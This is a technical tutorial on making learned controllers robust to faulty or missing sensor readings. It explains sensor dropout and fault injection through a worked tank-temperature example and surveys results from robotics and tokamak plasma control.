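# Training learned controllers to tolerate corrupted and missing sensor readings

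## What a learned controller reads and how instruments fail

Fault-tolerant control is the branch of engineering that keeps a machine or process under control after part of it, such as an instrument, has failed. A thermometer or flow meter can give a wrong value, or none, while the equipment it measures is working properly, and an automatic controller that acts on the reading will then mishandle that equipment. Engineers have worked on this problem for decades, mostly with mathematical models of the machine or process. The problem has returned with learned controllers, because a neural network computes an output from whatever numbers it receives, and ordinary training rarely includes false ones.

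### A tank under feedback control

Feedback control is a loop. An instrument measures a quantity, a controller compares the measurement with the value the operator wants (the set point), and the controller moves a valve or a heater to shrink the difference. Then the cycle repeats. Take a tank of liquid whose temperature should stay constant, and write x(t) for the temperature at time step t in degrees C from its set point, so that x = 3 means three degrees too warm. A simple model of the tank is

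x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

Here u(t) is the heating or cooling the controller applies, in degrees per step. The factor 0.9 means that a tank left alone loses a tenth of its deviation at each step. The term w(t) is a random disturbance, such as a change in inflow temperature, with mean zero and variance 0.76. With no control, the variance V of the temperature settles where V = 0.81V + 0.76, which gives V = 4, a standard deviation of 2 degrees.

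Two thermometers measure the temperature x. Sensor 1 gives y1 = x + v1, where the noise v1 has variance 0.04, so its typical error is 0.2 degrees. Sensor 2 gives y2 = x + v2, where v2 has variance 1, so its typical error is 1 degree.

The true condition of a plant is its *state*, and its instrument readings are the *observation*. A *policy* is the rule that turns observations into control actions. For the tank, a good policy is u = −0.9y1, which cancels the deviation measured by sensor 1. Substituting it into the model gives x(t+1) = w(t) − 0.9v1(t), with a variance of 0.79. No policy can achieve a variance below 0.76, because each disturbance arrives after the controller has chosen its action.

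This tank can be controlled without a neural network, but the rule is much harder to write down for plants with many interacting variables and strongly nonlinear behaviour. Reinforcement learning offers a way to find one by trial and error. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) sets out its ingredients for chemical engineers: a state such as temperature and concentration, a control input such as coolant flow, a model of how the state changes, and a cost that penalises distance from the target or energy use. Much of the literature uses a *reward* instead, which is the cost with its sign reversed. The tank's reward at each step could be −x(t)², so that the average cost is the mean squared deviation from the set point.

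Training usually takes place in a simulator. The simulated tank starts at some temperature, the policy chooses an action, and the simulator computes the next temperature and the reward. After many such steps, the learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the total reward, and the cycle repeats. Training in a simulator avoids a lot of bad control on the real plant, and data from real batches are expensive. But the simulator only approximates the plant. Bloor and colleagues describe work on bioprocesses in which a policy trained at length on an approximate model, then kept learning online to adapt to the true dynamics. *Transfer* is how well performance in simulation carries over to the real equipment.

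Even when every sensor works, noise means the readings reveal the state only in part, which makes the task a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The best action then depends on the whole history of readings and actions, from which the controller can work out how probable each state is. If sensors can also fail, their condition is another unknown. A reading of 2 degrees above the set point from sensor 1 could come from a working sensor in a tank that is 2 degrees too warm, or from a sensor that reads 2 degrees high in a tank at its set point.

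Training also determines how much weight the controller gives each instrument. In a simulator where sensor 1 is always healthy, it makes sense to weight each of the two thermometers by the inverse of its noise variance, which gives sensor 1 a share of 25/26, or 96%. A policy that learns well will end up close to that. This weighting is correct for the simulator, but it makes the plant depend almost wholly on one thermometer.

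### The fault types

*Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications* (Balaban, Saxena and colleagues, 2009) defines a sensor fault as an unexpected deviation in the observed signal when nothing is wrong with the system under test. It sorts faults by their effect on the signal, regardless of physical cause, into bias, drift, scaling, noise and "hard faults", in which the output sticks at some level or drops to zero. Any of these faults may be intermittent, and intermittent faults are the hardest to track.

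Later work on learned models adds some fault types that matter for control. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) includes spikes and saturation in a benchmark for virtual sensors, which calculate a quantity from other measurements. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) includes missing data. The table below gives each type's formula and its effect on the tank when the policy is u = −0.9y1 and sensor 1 is faulty. In the formulas, x is the true value, v is the ordinary noise and y is the reading.

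| Fault | Reading | Effect on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | y = x + b + v, with b constant | Settles 0.9b from the set point, on the opposite side |
| Drift | y = x + d(t) + v, for example d(t) = rt | Moves away from the set point as the offset grows |
| Scaling | y = ax + v | Corrections too weak if a is below 1, too strong if above; unstable beyond about a = 2.1 |
| Excess noise | y = x + v + e, with e random and large | Variance rises by 0.81 times the variance of e |
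| Spikes | y = x + v + s, with s zero at nearly every step | A spike of 5 degrees causes an error of 4.5 degrees, for one step |
| Stuck value | y = c | Constant action; the average temperature moves to −9c |
| Saturation | y = x + v, cut off at −h and h | None inside the range, weak corrections outside it |
| Missing value | no y | Depends on what stands in for the reading |

Fault names differ between papers. Balaban and colleagues define the noise fault as y = noise, a random series independent of the true value, whereas the two benchmarks add noise to the true signal. Windmann and colleagues use "drift" for a constant offset over the input window, which is called bias in the older scheme.

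The physical causes of these faults help predict which ones a thermometer is likely to have. In a thermocouple, Balaban and colleagues attribute bias to a change in the reference temperature or to a failing bond that leaves the junction cooler than the surface it should measure. They attribute drift to slow changes in the metal at high temperature. A platinum resistance thermometer exposed to heat can drift by several degrees a year. Spikes can come from outside the sensing element. Windmann and colleagues mention out-of-range readings that the data system stores as a special code and later decodes as an extreme value. Missing values often come in groups because maintenance or a power cut takes every channel offline at once.

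The size of a fault matters as much as its type. The published scaling faults that Balaban and colleagues collected, mostly from accelerometers, had factors between 0.3 and 0.7 or between 2.5 and 4.8. In the tank, a factor of 0.45, the median of the low group, raises the variance only from 0.79 to 1.05. With a factor of 2.5, every correction overshoots by more than the error it was meant to remove, and the oscillation grows without limit. Balaban and colleagues found few recorded cases of real sensor faults, so their table is a guide to the size of faults but not to how often each type occurs in plants.

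A sensor stuck at an ordinary value can do more harm than a biased one. Suppose sensor 1 freezes at 0.5 degrees. The policy then applies 0.45 degrees of cooling at every step, regardless of the tank's temperature, which sinks to an average of 4.5 degrees below the set point. A bias of the same size would shift the temperature by less than half a degree, because a biased sensor still responds to temperature changes and so keeps the feedback loop closed. The benchmark of Brandt and colleagues, which used recorded and simulated data and no controller, also found stuck values more harmful than bias. Averaged over nine models, a stuck value nearly doubled the estimation error (1.92 times the error on clean data), bias came next at 1.81 times, and the milder form of saturation raised the error by only 7%.

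The standard fault for the tank is a bias of 2 degrees on sensor 1. Under the policy u = −0.9y1 the tank settles 1.8 degrees too cold, and the mean squared deviation rises from 0.79 to 4.03, slightly worse than having no controller. Adding sensor 2 with its proper weight of 1/26 only reduces the deviation to 3.79.

### Announced and silent faults

In an *announced fault*, the controller receives a signal that a reading is missing. For example, when a cable breaks and the data system receives nothing, it can signal this through a *missingness flag*, an extra input that is 1 when a sensor's value is present and 0 when it is absent. In a *silent fault*, the reading looks valid but is wrong, and nothing marks it. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a literature review of autonomous systems, makes a similar distinction between a sensor that disconnects and a system that keeps running on a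 wrong picture of the world, and lists sensor drift among the causes. Designers of wireless sensor networks speak of hard and soft faults. According to *An Open-Source Wireless Sensor Node Platform with Active Node-Level Reliability*, other nodes easily notice a node that has stopped sending messages, while one that keeps sending corrupted data is more dangerous and harder to detect.

The standard fault shows how well feedback can hide a silent error. The tank averages −1.8 degrees, so sensor 1, with its bias of +2, averages −1.8 + 2 = 0.2. The controller has pushed this average back to within 0.2 degrees of the set point, and the reading's scatter is the same as before the fault, so an alarm on unusual values of y1 would not trip. Only sensor 2, which now averages −1.8, shows evidence of the fault, and its noise makes that evidence less clear at any single step.

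Small sensor errors are hard to identify even with a purpose-built detector. Balaban and colleagues added artificial faults to data from an electromechanical actuator on a test stand and trained a neural network to identify each fault. When the temperature bias was small, the network detected a fault but could not identify it in up to 18% of cases. Part of the difficulty was that a jammed or worn ball screw also heats the actuator, so a higher reading could come from real heating or from a faulty temperature sensor.

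If the fault in sensor 1 is known, the controller can drop that sensor and use u = −0.5y2, a lower gain that suits the noisier sensor 2. This reduces the mean squared deviation from 4.03 to 1.20. A policy can learn to do this if training sometimes removes sensor 1, so that the policy has to rely on sensor 2 alone. But this training helps only when the policy can detect that sensor 1 is missing. It doesn't help with the 2-degree bias, because sensor 1 is still present and the policy keeps using it as before.

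Brandt and colleagues measured this gap on learned virtual sensors. They trained one version of a transformer, a common neural-network architecture, with *sensor dropout*, which removes whole sensors at random during training by setting their values to the average. They then corrupted one input channel at a time on nine datasets. When they assumed a reliable detector that replaced the faulty channel with its average, the dropout version's error was 1.034 times its error on clean data, against 1.718 for the plain transformer. With ten kinds of undetected fault, the ratios were 1.482 and 1.716. But sensor dropout had made the model less accurate on clean data, so its absolute error under undetected faults was about 10% higher than the plain transformer's. Under excess noise, even its ratio was worse, at 1.890 against 1.839. These are estimators on fixed datasets, whereas a controller's errors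 also feed back into the plant, so the results give little indication of how large the gap would be in a control loop. The reason for the gap, that a noisy channel looks nothing like the blank one the network saw in training, should still apply.

A data system can also turn an announced fault into a silent one by filling a gap without passing on a flag. Systems commonly fill gaps with the last valid reading, a simple form of *imputation*, which means putting a constant or an estimate in place of a missing value. Windmann and colleagues did this in their benchmark and noted that missing data and stuck sensors then both reach the model as flat stretches of signal. A flag would mark the gap, but a stuck sensor would need a separate fault detector. Filling with zero causes the same problem in the tank, where zero is also the reading when the temperature is perfect.

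### Two routes to tolerance

*A Survey on Data Quality for Dependable Monitoring in Wireless Sensor Networks* (Jesus, Casimiro and Oliveira, 2017) distinguishes masking faults by design from assessing data quality while the system runs, and methods for learned controllers divide similarly. In the first approach, designers change the training so that the policy can handle faults by itself. They remove sensors at random, add artificial errors to the simulator (*fault injection*), search for the most damaging error, or give the policy a memory of past readings. The second approach checks the readings before the policy uses them. A model of the plant uses the remaining instruments to predict what each sensor should show, and the difference between reading and prediction, the *residual*, reveals faults that the controller can then work around. Control engineers call the corresponding designs passive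 and active fault-tolerant control. The two approaches combine easily, because a detector can tell the policy which sensor has failed, and sensor dropout handles such announced faults well. Brandt and colleagues obtained their reported 1.034 with this combination, assuming a perfect detector.

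## Training with sensors removed at random

Sensor dropout prepares a policy for losing a sensor by removing sensors at random during training. Liu, Siravuru and colleagues (2017) introduced the method to reinforcement learning under this name in *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation*. They adapted it from ordinary dropout, which switches off random units in a neural network during training to reduce overfitting.

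### The procedure

The designer first decides which sensors can be removed, and in what combinations. Liu and colleagues trained a car in the racing simulator TORCS with three groups of sensors: physical measurements such as speed, a laser range finder, and a camera. Three groups give 2³ − 1 = 7 combinations with at least one group working, and the algorithm chose each with equal probability. With a hundred sensors it is easier to remove each one independently with a fixed probability, since the chance of losing all of them is then negligible. Sensors that fail together should be removed together. The masking test in *RESCAST-100K* (2026), a dataset for forecasting household energy use and indoor temperature, removes whole groups such as the weather channels, because a weather feed can fail as a unit.

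Designers also match the length of the removal to the fault they expect. A broken thermometer stays broken until someone replaces it, so a designer who expects that fault removes the sensor for a whole training run. For lost network messages, the designer randomly chooses which readings to remove at every step.

A network with a fixed number of inputs still needs a value for each missing sensor. Designers usually shift every input to have mean zero and then fill the gap with zero, which stands for the sensor's average reading. Liu and colleagues also multiplied the remaining signals by the total number of signals divided by the number still present, which keeps the sum reaching the next layer at its usual size. In the tank, if one of the two thermometers were lost, the shifted reading from the other would be doubled.

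Missingness flags distinguish actual readings of zero from zeros that replace missing readings. With flags, the tank's policy has four inputs: y1, y2, m1 and m2. When sensor 1 is missing, the policy receives 0, y2, 0 and 1. Training is otherwise unchanged. The simulator computes the reward from the true temperature, whatever the policy receives.

Random removal stops when the policy runs on the plant. When the data system or a fault detector reports a dead sensor, the software inserts the same fill value and flag as in training, and the policy keeps running with unchanged weights. If a fault goes undetected, the software does not replace the sensor's reading, and the policy receives it with a flag of 1, which marks it as valid.

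Liu and colleagues tested announced failures by blocking sensor groups at random in the simulator. The policy trained without dropout did poorly. Ordinary dropout helped less than sensor dropout, which produced a policy that could drive with both the laser and the camera blocked. With mild sensor noise, the score of the sensor-dropout policy fell by 9.8%, against 51.7% for a controller that switched between three separately trained single-sensor policies. Because the two systems also differed in design, this comparison does not isolate the effect of dropout.

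They also added a penalty for disagreement between the policy's actions under different sensor combinations. With one of their two learning algorithms, the variance of the steering command across combinations was 0.118 without dropout, 0.082 with dropout and 0.014 with both dropout and the penalty. In a plant, a policy whose actions agree across sensor combinations will not jerk a valve when a sensor drops out.

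### What dropout does to the tank's weights

The simplest learner for the tank estimates the temperature as a·y1 + b·y2 and picks the weights a and b that minimise the mean squared error. Suppose it uses data from the tank with no control, where x has variance 4. The two readings then have variances 4.04 and 5, and their covariance with each other and with x is 4. The best weights solve

4.04a + 4b = 4
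4a + 5b = 4

which gives a = 0.952 and b = 0.038. Now keep each sensor with probability 0.8, independently, and put zero in place of a removed reading. Most terms in these equations involve one sensor and shrink by a factor of 0.8. The product of the two readings needs both sensors, so it shrinks by 0.8² = 0.64. Dividing everything by 0.8 leaves

4.04a + 3.2b = 4
3.2a + 5b = 4

and the weights become a = 0.723 and b = 0.337. Random removal makes each sensor a less reliable substitute for the other in the data, so the best fit draws on both.

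This makes the estimate less sensitive to a silent fault. A bias of 2 degrees on sensor 1 now shifts the estimate by 2 × 0.723 = 1.45 degrees, instead of 1.90. But the estimate is less accurate when nothing is wrong. Its error variance rises from 0.038 to 0.149, mostly because the noise of sensor 2 now contributes much more. If the controller applies u = −0.9 times the estimate, the mean squared deviation falls from 3.78 to 2.40 under the bias and rises from 0.79 to 0.87 in normal operation. Dropping the biased sensor altogether gave 1.20, so dropout removes only part of the increase caused by the bias.

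If flags show which sensors are working, an ideal learner can fit separate weights for each combination. It returns to weights of 0.952 and 0.038 when both sensors work, and uses a weight of 0.8 when only sensor 2 works.

| Condition | No dropout | Dropout, no flags | Dropout with flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error variance, both sensors healthy | 0.038 | 0.149 | 0.038 |
| Error variance, sensor 1 missing | 3.70 | 1.87 | 0.80 |
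| Error variance, sensor 2 missing | 0.045 | 0.328 | 0.040 |
| Shift from a 2-degree bias on sensor 1 | 1.90 | 1.45 | 1.90 |

When the learner also receives flags showing which readings are present, it handles flagged sensor loss about as well as possible but loses all protection against bias that the flags don't reveal. Every reading with a flag of 1 was uncorrupted in its training data, so the best fit relies on such readings completely.

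A neural network without flags may produce results close to those in the last column. A working thermometer almost never reads exactly zero, so a network, unlike the linear rule, can learn to treat an exact zero as a missing value. The protection against bias that dropout gives in the middle column therefore depends partly on the learner being too simple to tell when a sensor is missing.

### Dropping hidden units to handle noise

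*Roll-Drop* (Campanaro, De Martini and colleagues, 2023) used dropout to help a four-legged robot's controller tolerate noisy readings. It switched off units inside the network instead of whole sensors, and only during rollouts, when the policy acts in the simulator and collects experience. All units were active when the algorithm adjusted the weights. Switching off a unit changes the action a little, which puts the robot in a slightly different posture, so the policy gets practice at recovering. The designer has to tune only the dropout probability and does not need a noise model for every sensor.

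Training converged with a dropout probability of 0.01% but diverged at 0.025% and above, whereas supervised learning commonly uses 20% to 50%. Campanaro and colleagues then ran the policy 100 times at each noise level in a simulator with mildly rough ground, and counted a run as a success if the robot walked at least a metre in the right direction without falling. With random errors of up to 25% of each reading, the policy succeeded in about 80% of runs, and the alternatives succeeded in fewer than 40%.

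These errors average out to zero, so the result provides evidence about noise but little about bias or stuck sensors. Campanaro and colleagues tested sensor noise only in simulation. They also ran the policy on a real Unitree A1 robot, but that trial tested a mismatch in motor control settings between the simulator and the robot.

### The Robust Multimodal Encoder

*Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust to Sensor Failure* (Peri, Pandit and colleagues, 2024) contains the most detailed test of sensor dropout on a physical machine. Its network is called the Robust Multimodal Encoder. An encoder is the part of a network that condenses the raw inputs into a list of numbers for the rest of the policy to use.

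Peri and colleagues treat cameras and small sensors differently. A separate network turns each camera image into a vector of 512 numbers, and a small transformer combines the vectors. Because a transformer can take any number of vectors, the encoder can leave out a missing camera instead of filling in a value. The joint and body sensors go into one ordinary network, together with flags that mark missing readings. Peri and colleagues first tried to feed each small sensor to the transformer separately, but training was unstable, and in the version with the most attention heads (parallel units of the transformer), only one of five training attempts produced a working policy. During training, the algorithm picks a random subset of the inputs, never all of them, and drops each member of that subset with a fixed probability.

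The encoder was compared with two ways of repairing the input to a standard policy. Zero fill replaced each missing reading with zero, while learned imputation used a separate network to predict the reading from the previous ten states. The tests covered Walker, a simulated two-legged figure with seven sensors, and a simulation of Cassie, a real two-legged robot. Zero fill worked on Walker when the lost sensor hardly mattered, but the total reward in the worst cases was only a fifth to a twentieth of that in the best. On simulated Cassie it failed completely. Learned imputation did better but still fell well short of the encoder.

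On simulated Cassie, the imputation network's predicted readings were accurate for the first 5 to 10 steps, but their errors grew sharply after 15 to 20. The robot struggled to balance and fell after about 250 steps. Peri and colleagues suggest that a small error in the predicted reading leads to an unusual posture, for which the network had little training data, and so to a larger error at the next step. Using a longer history of 50 steps did not help much.

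Results were similar for cameras in simulated manipulation tasks. In one task, a robot arm always succeeded in picking up a cube when every camera input worked. When one input failed, the average success rate was 0.86 with dropout training and 0.17 for the same encoder without it. The encoder alone is therefore not enough to handle a failed input, at least for cameras.

Peri and colleagues then moved the policy from simulation to the real Cassie and simulated the loss of up to four joint sensors, those on the left and right shins and tarsi (the segments below the shins). They timed the robot walking 8 feet at a commanded 0.25 metres per second, which should take 9.7 seconds, and turning a full circle, which should take 24 seconds. Each time in the table is an average of two trials. The standard policy received zeros for the missing sensors.

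| Sensors lost | Walk, standard policy (s) | Walk, new encoder (s) | Turn, standard policy (s) | Turn, new encoder (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 10.1 | 25.0 | 25.1 |
| Left shin | fell | 9.3 | fell | 25.2 |
| Right shin | fell | 9.2 | fell | 25.4 |
| Left tarsus | 12.0 | 7.8 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| Right tarsus | 13.0 | 8.1 | 32.5 | 26.9 |
| Both shins | fell | 8.7 | fell | 25.4 |
| All four | fell | 7.7 | fell | 25.4 |

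The difference between falling and walking is large enough to trust despite the small number of trials, but the smaller differences are not. With all four sensors lost, the robot covered the distance in 7.7 seconds, faster than with none lost, but this was about a quarter faster than the commanded speed. All four sensors were on joints without motors. Peri and colleagues did not remove any sensor that the low-level motor control needs, so the trials do not cover the most damaging losses. Cassie's policy was also a recurrent network, whose memory may have helped it do without the missing angles.

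The extra training time varied a lot between tasks. Training took 70.1 hours instead of 70 for Cassie, 20 instead of 13 for picking up a cube, and 3.1 instead of 1 for Walker. The average increase was 72%, or 27% without Walker.

Peri and colleagues explicitly assume that the robot already knows which sensors have failed, so all of these results concern known faults. They also assume that the remaining sensors carry enough information to choose a good action. *Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (2026) shows the effect of losing that information in a study of event detection with eight sensor channels and no controller. It measures performance by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. With four channels lost, dropout training raised the AUC from 0.741 to 0.982. With seven lost, dropout training raised it only from 0.543 to 0.586.

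Removing sensors at random can also make a policy worse even when every sensor works. Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, used human demonstrations to train a real two-armed robot on six tasks, such as closing a zipper, with camera images, motor currents and a written instruction as inputs. With all inputs working, the ordinary policy completed 14 of 30 trials, and a policy trained with randomly chosen inputs removed completed 4. A policy trained with removal of whichever input the network relied on most completed 15. When the camera images cut out intermittently, this targeted policy still completed 15, while the ordinary policy completed 2. The targeted policy also had an extra training term, and each task had only five trials, so random selection may not explain the whole difference. Removing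 all sensors equally often can also leave one sensor whose loss still does severe harm, so Stahlhofen, Hermes and colleagues (2026), in *Admissable*, more often remove the sensors whose loss does the most damage.

### Uses in process control

Few papers from 2025 and 2026 seem to use sensor dropout in process control. *Closed-Loop CO2 Storage Control With History-Based Reinforcement Learning and Latent Model-Based Adaptation* (2026) uses random masking to train a controller for underground carbon dioxide storage, but masks only the simulator data given to the critics, the networks that score the policy's actions during training. The policy itself uses measurements at the wells, which are not masked. *Toward Goal-Agnostic Joint-Embedding Predictive Control of Partial Differential Equations* (2026) is closer to sensor dropout because it trains an encoder on incomplete snapshots of a physical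 field. In training, 15% of the snapshots are complete and the rest have 30% to 90% of the field hidden. The tests then remove 5% to 25% of the points, which measures tolerance to missing data but does not involve instruments on a plant.

The closest example to a process plant is a fusion experiment. In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to control the shape of the plasma, a very hot ionised gas, in the DIII-D tokamak, which confines it with magnetic fields. The policy reads 114 magnetic sensors. In each simulated training run, the algorithm removed each sensor with probability 0.3 and replaced its readings with its running average until the run ended. The policy received no flags showing which sensors were missing.

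They chose the 30% removal rate by comparing policies trained at different rates. In real sessions 33 of the 114 sensors were out of service, and they tested each policy in the simulator with those 33 missing. The average shape error was 5.4 cm for the policy trained with 10% removal and 4.1 cm for the one trained with 30%. The error at 50% was slightly lower, 3.9 cm, but that policy lost the required type of plasma shape on some targets. A policy trained with exactly those 33 sensors missing had an error of 3.4 cm, 0.7 cm less than the 30% policy, which was trained to handle any combination of missing sensors.

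It is less clear that dropout was necessary. In a separate comparison of network components, Sorokin and colleagues trained a policy without dropout and tested it with the same 33 sensors missing. Its shape error was 4.0 cm, about the same as that of the policy trained with 30% removal. This result weakens the case that dropout produced the robustness, and it is hard to reconcile with the 5.4 cm error of the policy trained with 10% removal.

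The policy trained with 30% removal then controlled two real discharges at DIII-D, with average shape errors between 2.6 and 3.4 cm. Inspections before each discharge identified which sensors were out of service, and that set stayed fixed, so no sensor failed while the policy was in control. No policy trained without removal was run on the machine for comparison. In one discharge, the X-point, where the plasma boundary crosses itself, was 6.9 cm from its target, compared with 1.0 cm in the training simulator and 2.8 cm in a second simulator. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that one cause may be a constant offset in the machine's raw magnetic readings, which the standard reconstruction software already corrects. If they are right, the policy was receiving biased readings with nothing to mark them as biased, and training with sensors removed had not prepared it for that.

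## Training with biased, drifting and stuck readings

Sensor dropout prepares a policy for missing readings, but a biased or stuck sensor still returns a number. Fault injection adds such wrong readings during training, and the policy loses reward whenever one leads to a bad action. The designer's choice of faults largely determines what the policy can learn.

### What injected faults do to the tank's weights

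Take the linear rule for the tank again, which estimates the temperature as a·y1 + b·y2 from data in which x has variance 4. During training the designer now gives sensor 1 a random bias with mean zero and variance 1 and holds it constant for a whole run. The variance of y1 rises from 4.04 to 5.04, and nothing else changes in the equations for the best weights:

5.04a + 4b = 4
4a + 5b = 4

The solution is a = 0.435 and b = 0.452. A bias of 2 degrees on sensor 1 now shifts the estimate by 0.87 degrees, down from 1.90. But the error variance with healthy sensors rises about sevenfold, from 0.038 to 0.263, because the rule puts about half its weight on the noisier thermometer.

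These weights depend only on the variance of the bias, so a fresh random error of variance 1 at every step would have produced the same weights. A rule without memory uses one pair of readings at a time, and a constant offset looks the same as a momentary error in a single pair. Telling them apart takes many readings, because noise averages out over time and a bias does not. A memoryless policy therefore treats random bias as extra noise, and its main defence is to rely less on the sensor at all times, even when the sensor is working correctly.

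The table gives the results for other amounts of injected bias. Its last two columns show the tank's mean squared deviation when the controller applies −0.9 times the estimate.

| Variance of injected bias | Weights on sensors 1 and 2 | Error variance, healthy | Shift from a 2-degree bias | Tank, healthy | Tank, 2-degree bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.952, 0.038 | 0.038 | 1.90 | 0.79 | 3.78 |
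| 0.25 | 0.734, 0.213 | 0.078 | 1.47 | 0.82 | 2.74 |
| 1 | 0.435, 0.452 | 0.263 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 1.70 |
| 4 | 0.165, 0.668 | 0.558 | 0.33 | 1.15 | 1.27 |
| Very large | 0, 0.8 | 0.800 | 0 | 1.32 | 1.32 |

A variance of 0.25 protects about as well as removing each sensor a fifth of the time, which left a shift of 1.45 degrees. It also adds much less error in normal operation (0.078 against 0.149). A variance of 1 improves the tank's average performance over time only if sensor 1 has a 2-degree bias more than about 7% of the time. A plant owner might still accept it for a rarer fault, to limit the damage when the fault occurs.

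Drift affects the weights in much the same way as a constant bias. If an offset grows steadily from zero, its average variance over the run is a third of its final variance, so a drift with a final variance of 3 gives the same weights as a constant bias of variance 1. Stuck readings shift more weight away from sensor 1 than blank readings do, because a stuck reading adds a wrong value to the estimate and a blank one adds nothing. If sensor 1 sticks in a fifth of the runs, at a random value from its normal range, the best weights are 0.321 and 0.594, compared with 0.723 and 0.337 when the same fraction of readings is blank.

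Unlike the linear rule, a neural network can change the weights according to the readings. Suppose that 10% of the training runs have a bias of variance 10 and the rest have none. The average variance is still 1, so the linear rule learns the same weights as before. The network can also use the difference between the two thermometers. Judging by that difference alone, the probability that sensor 1 is faulty is 16% when the readings are 2 degrees apart and 97% when they are 4 degrees apart. The network can learn to ignore sensor 1 when the difference is as large as 4 degrees and keep using it otherwise. But the standard 2-degree bias usually produces a difference that could also come from sensor 2's noise, so a memoryless network would often miss it.

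In the bottom row of the table the rule ignores sensor 1 completely. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, found the same behaviour in a neural network. They trained policies on five simulated walking, running and swimming robots with Soft Actor-Critic, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and in one version added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the first sensor. They then tested every policy with noise on that sensor and with the sensor stuck at zero or at 5. The scores of the policy trained without noise dropped quickly under noise and failure. The policy trained with noise did better, and they conclude that it had learned to disregard the sensor.

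Ignoring the sensor worked well there because the robots hardly needed it. A controller that moved the joints in a fixed rhythm, without any sensor input, reached respectable scores on the same tasks. The result mainly shows that ordinary training can make a policy depend on an input it doesn't need, and that noise during training can remove the dependence. In the tank, by contrast, ignoring sensor 1 raises the deviation in normal operation from 0.79 to 1.32. If a plant has only one instrument for the controlled quantity, the controller may not be able to ignore that instrument.

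### Choosing the faults

A designer does not have to inject every type of fault, because some look alike to the policy. In *From Faults to Features*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2025) trained a car's virtual sensor with only three faults, which were replacing the reading with its average, adding a constant bias, and adding noise. Their network read windows of 20 samples covering one second of driving. A slow drift is practically constant over one second, so they assumed that bias could stand in for it. They assumed the same for spikes, saturation and scaling. They expected this to work less well with longer windows or slower sampling. The slope of a drift may be visible in several hours of plant data, so it makes sense to inject drift too when training a controller that reads windows that long.

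Designers often express the size of a fault in standard deviations of the normal signal. Brandt and colleagues drew their biases uniformly from −3 to 3 standard deviations. This is convenient when the sensors measure different things, but the largest bias in physical units then depends on the data. The uncontrolled tank has a standard deviation of 2 degrees, so the limit would be 6 degrees. In data from the well-controlled tank, the standard deviation is 0.89 degrees and the limit is only 2.7 degrees, although the thermometer and its possible faults are the same. Knowledge of how the instrument behaves is a better guide where engineers have it. For example, fouling can shift the reading of a dissolved-oxygen sensor in a wastewater plant by about 1 mg per litre in a month, so an episode of a few days could use a constant bias of up to that size.

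The start time of a fault matters mostly for a policy with memory. If every injected fault is present from the first step, the policy never practises responding when a trusted sensor goes wrong. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments* (Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues, 2024) trained a simulated robot to navigate a 10 by 10 metre maze in which rectangular zones appeared at random places in each episode. One kind of zone turned the camera image black, and the other corrupted the laser scanner's distance readings with noise of up to 5 metres. Each fault began when the robot entered a zone and ended when it left. Policies trained with these zones did better when the sensors failed but generally worse in a maze without them. In a plant, a fault that occurs only at high temperature would similarly depend on the policy's actions.

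Training can lose its benefit when several sensors fail together. The tank's rule protected against bias by shifting weight to sensor 2, which was always healthy. If both thermometers read 2 degrees too high, the rule trained with a bias variance of 1 is wrong by 1.77 degrees, hardly better than the 1.98 degrees without such training. Sensors that share a power supply, a calibration procedure or the same dirty water can all go wrong in the same direction, so the designer should corrupt them together in at least some runs. The policy then needs another instrument, or a model of the plant, to detect the error.

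Severe faults from the start of training can also prevent learning. Campanaro and colleagues had this problem when they switched off too many hidden units in their walking robot's network. One solution is to begin with mild disturbances and widen the range as the policy improves. Boitel and Zhang (2026), in *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a simulated heating controller, although they varied the building and not its sensors. Their simulator had 25 parameters for properties such as the building's heat storage and the heat pump. A second network, trained alongside the policy, proposed new buildings, favoring physically plausible ones that the current policy could handle and that had been rare so far.

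The policy, which had memory, was scored on a combined penalty for electricity, discomfort and excessive operation at the equipment's limits. Its penalty was 8.7% higher on the standard building than that of a policy trained only on that building, but 51.4% lower on a building with different properties. Boitel and Zhang did not compare it with a policy trained on the full range of buildings from the beginning, so the contribution of gradually widening the range is unknown. The 51.4% figure comes from one sampled building, and they call the training run preliminary. The results still follow the pattern in the tank table, with a small loss under standard conditions and a gain under altered ones.

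### Learning to repair readings before learning the task

The method in *From Faults to Features* separates learning about faults from learning the task. In the first stage, pretraining, a transformer receives recorded sensor data with artificial errors and learns to restore the original values. The algorithm divides each batch of windows into three equal groups, one for each type of fault, and corrupts about 10% of the values. In the noise group, the errors have the same variance as the signal. The training loss counts only the corrupted values, so the network can't lower it by copying the healthy ones.

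A corrupted stretch lasts 20 samples on average, the length of the whole window, so with 11 sensors roughly one is wrong throughout. If stretches were shorter, the network could estimate the true values from the sensor's readings just before and after, but a full-length error forces it to use the other sensors. No flag marks the false values, so the network has to detect them by how badly they fit the other readings.

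In the second stage, the transformer's weights stay fixed, and a small new network trains on fault-free data to estimate the target quantity from the transformer's output. Here the target was the car's sideways velocity, which helps to determine the sideslip angle, the angle between the direction a car points and the direction it moves. Instruments that measure this angle directly are too expensive for ordinary cars.

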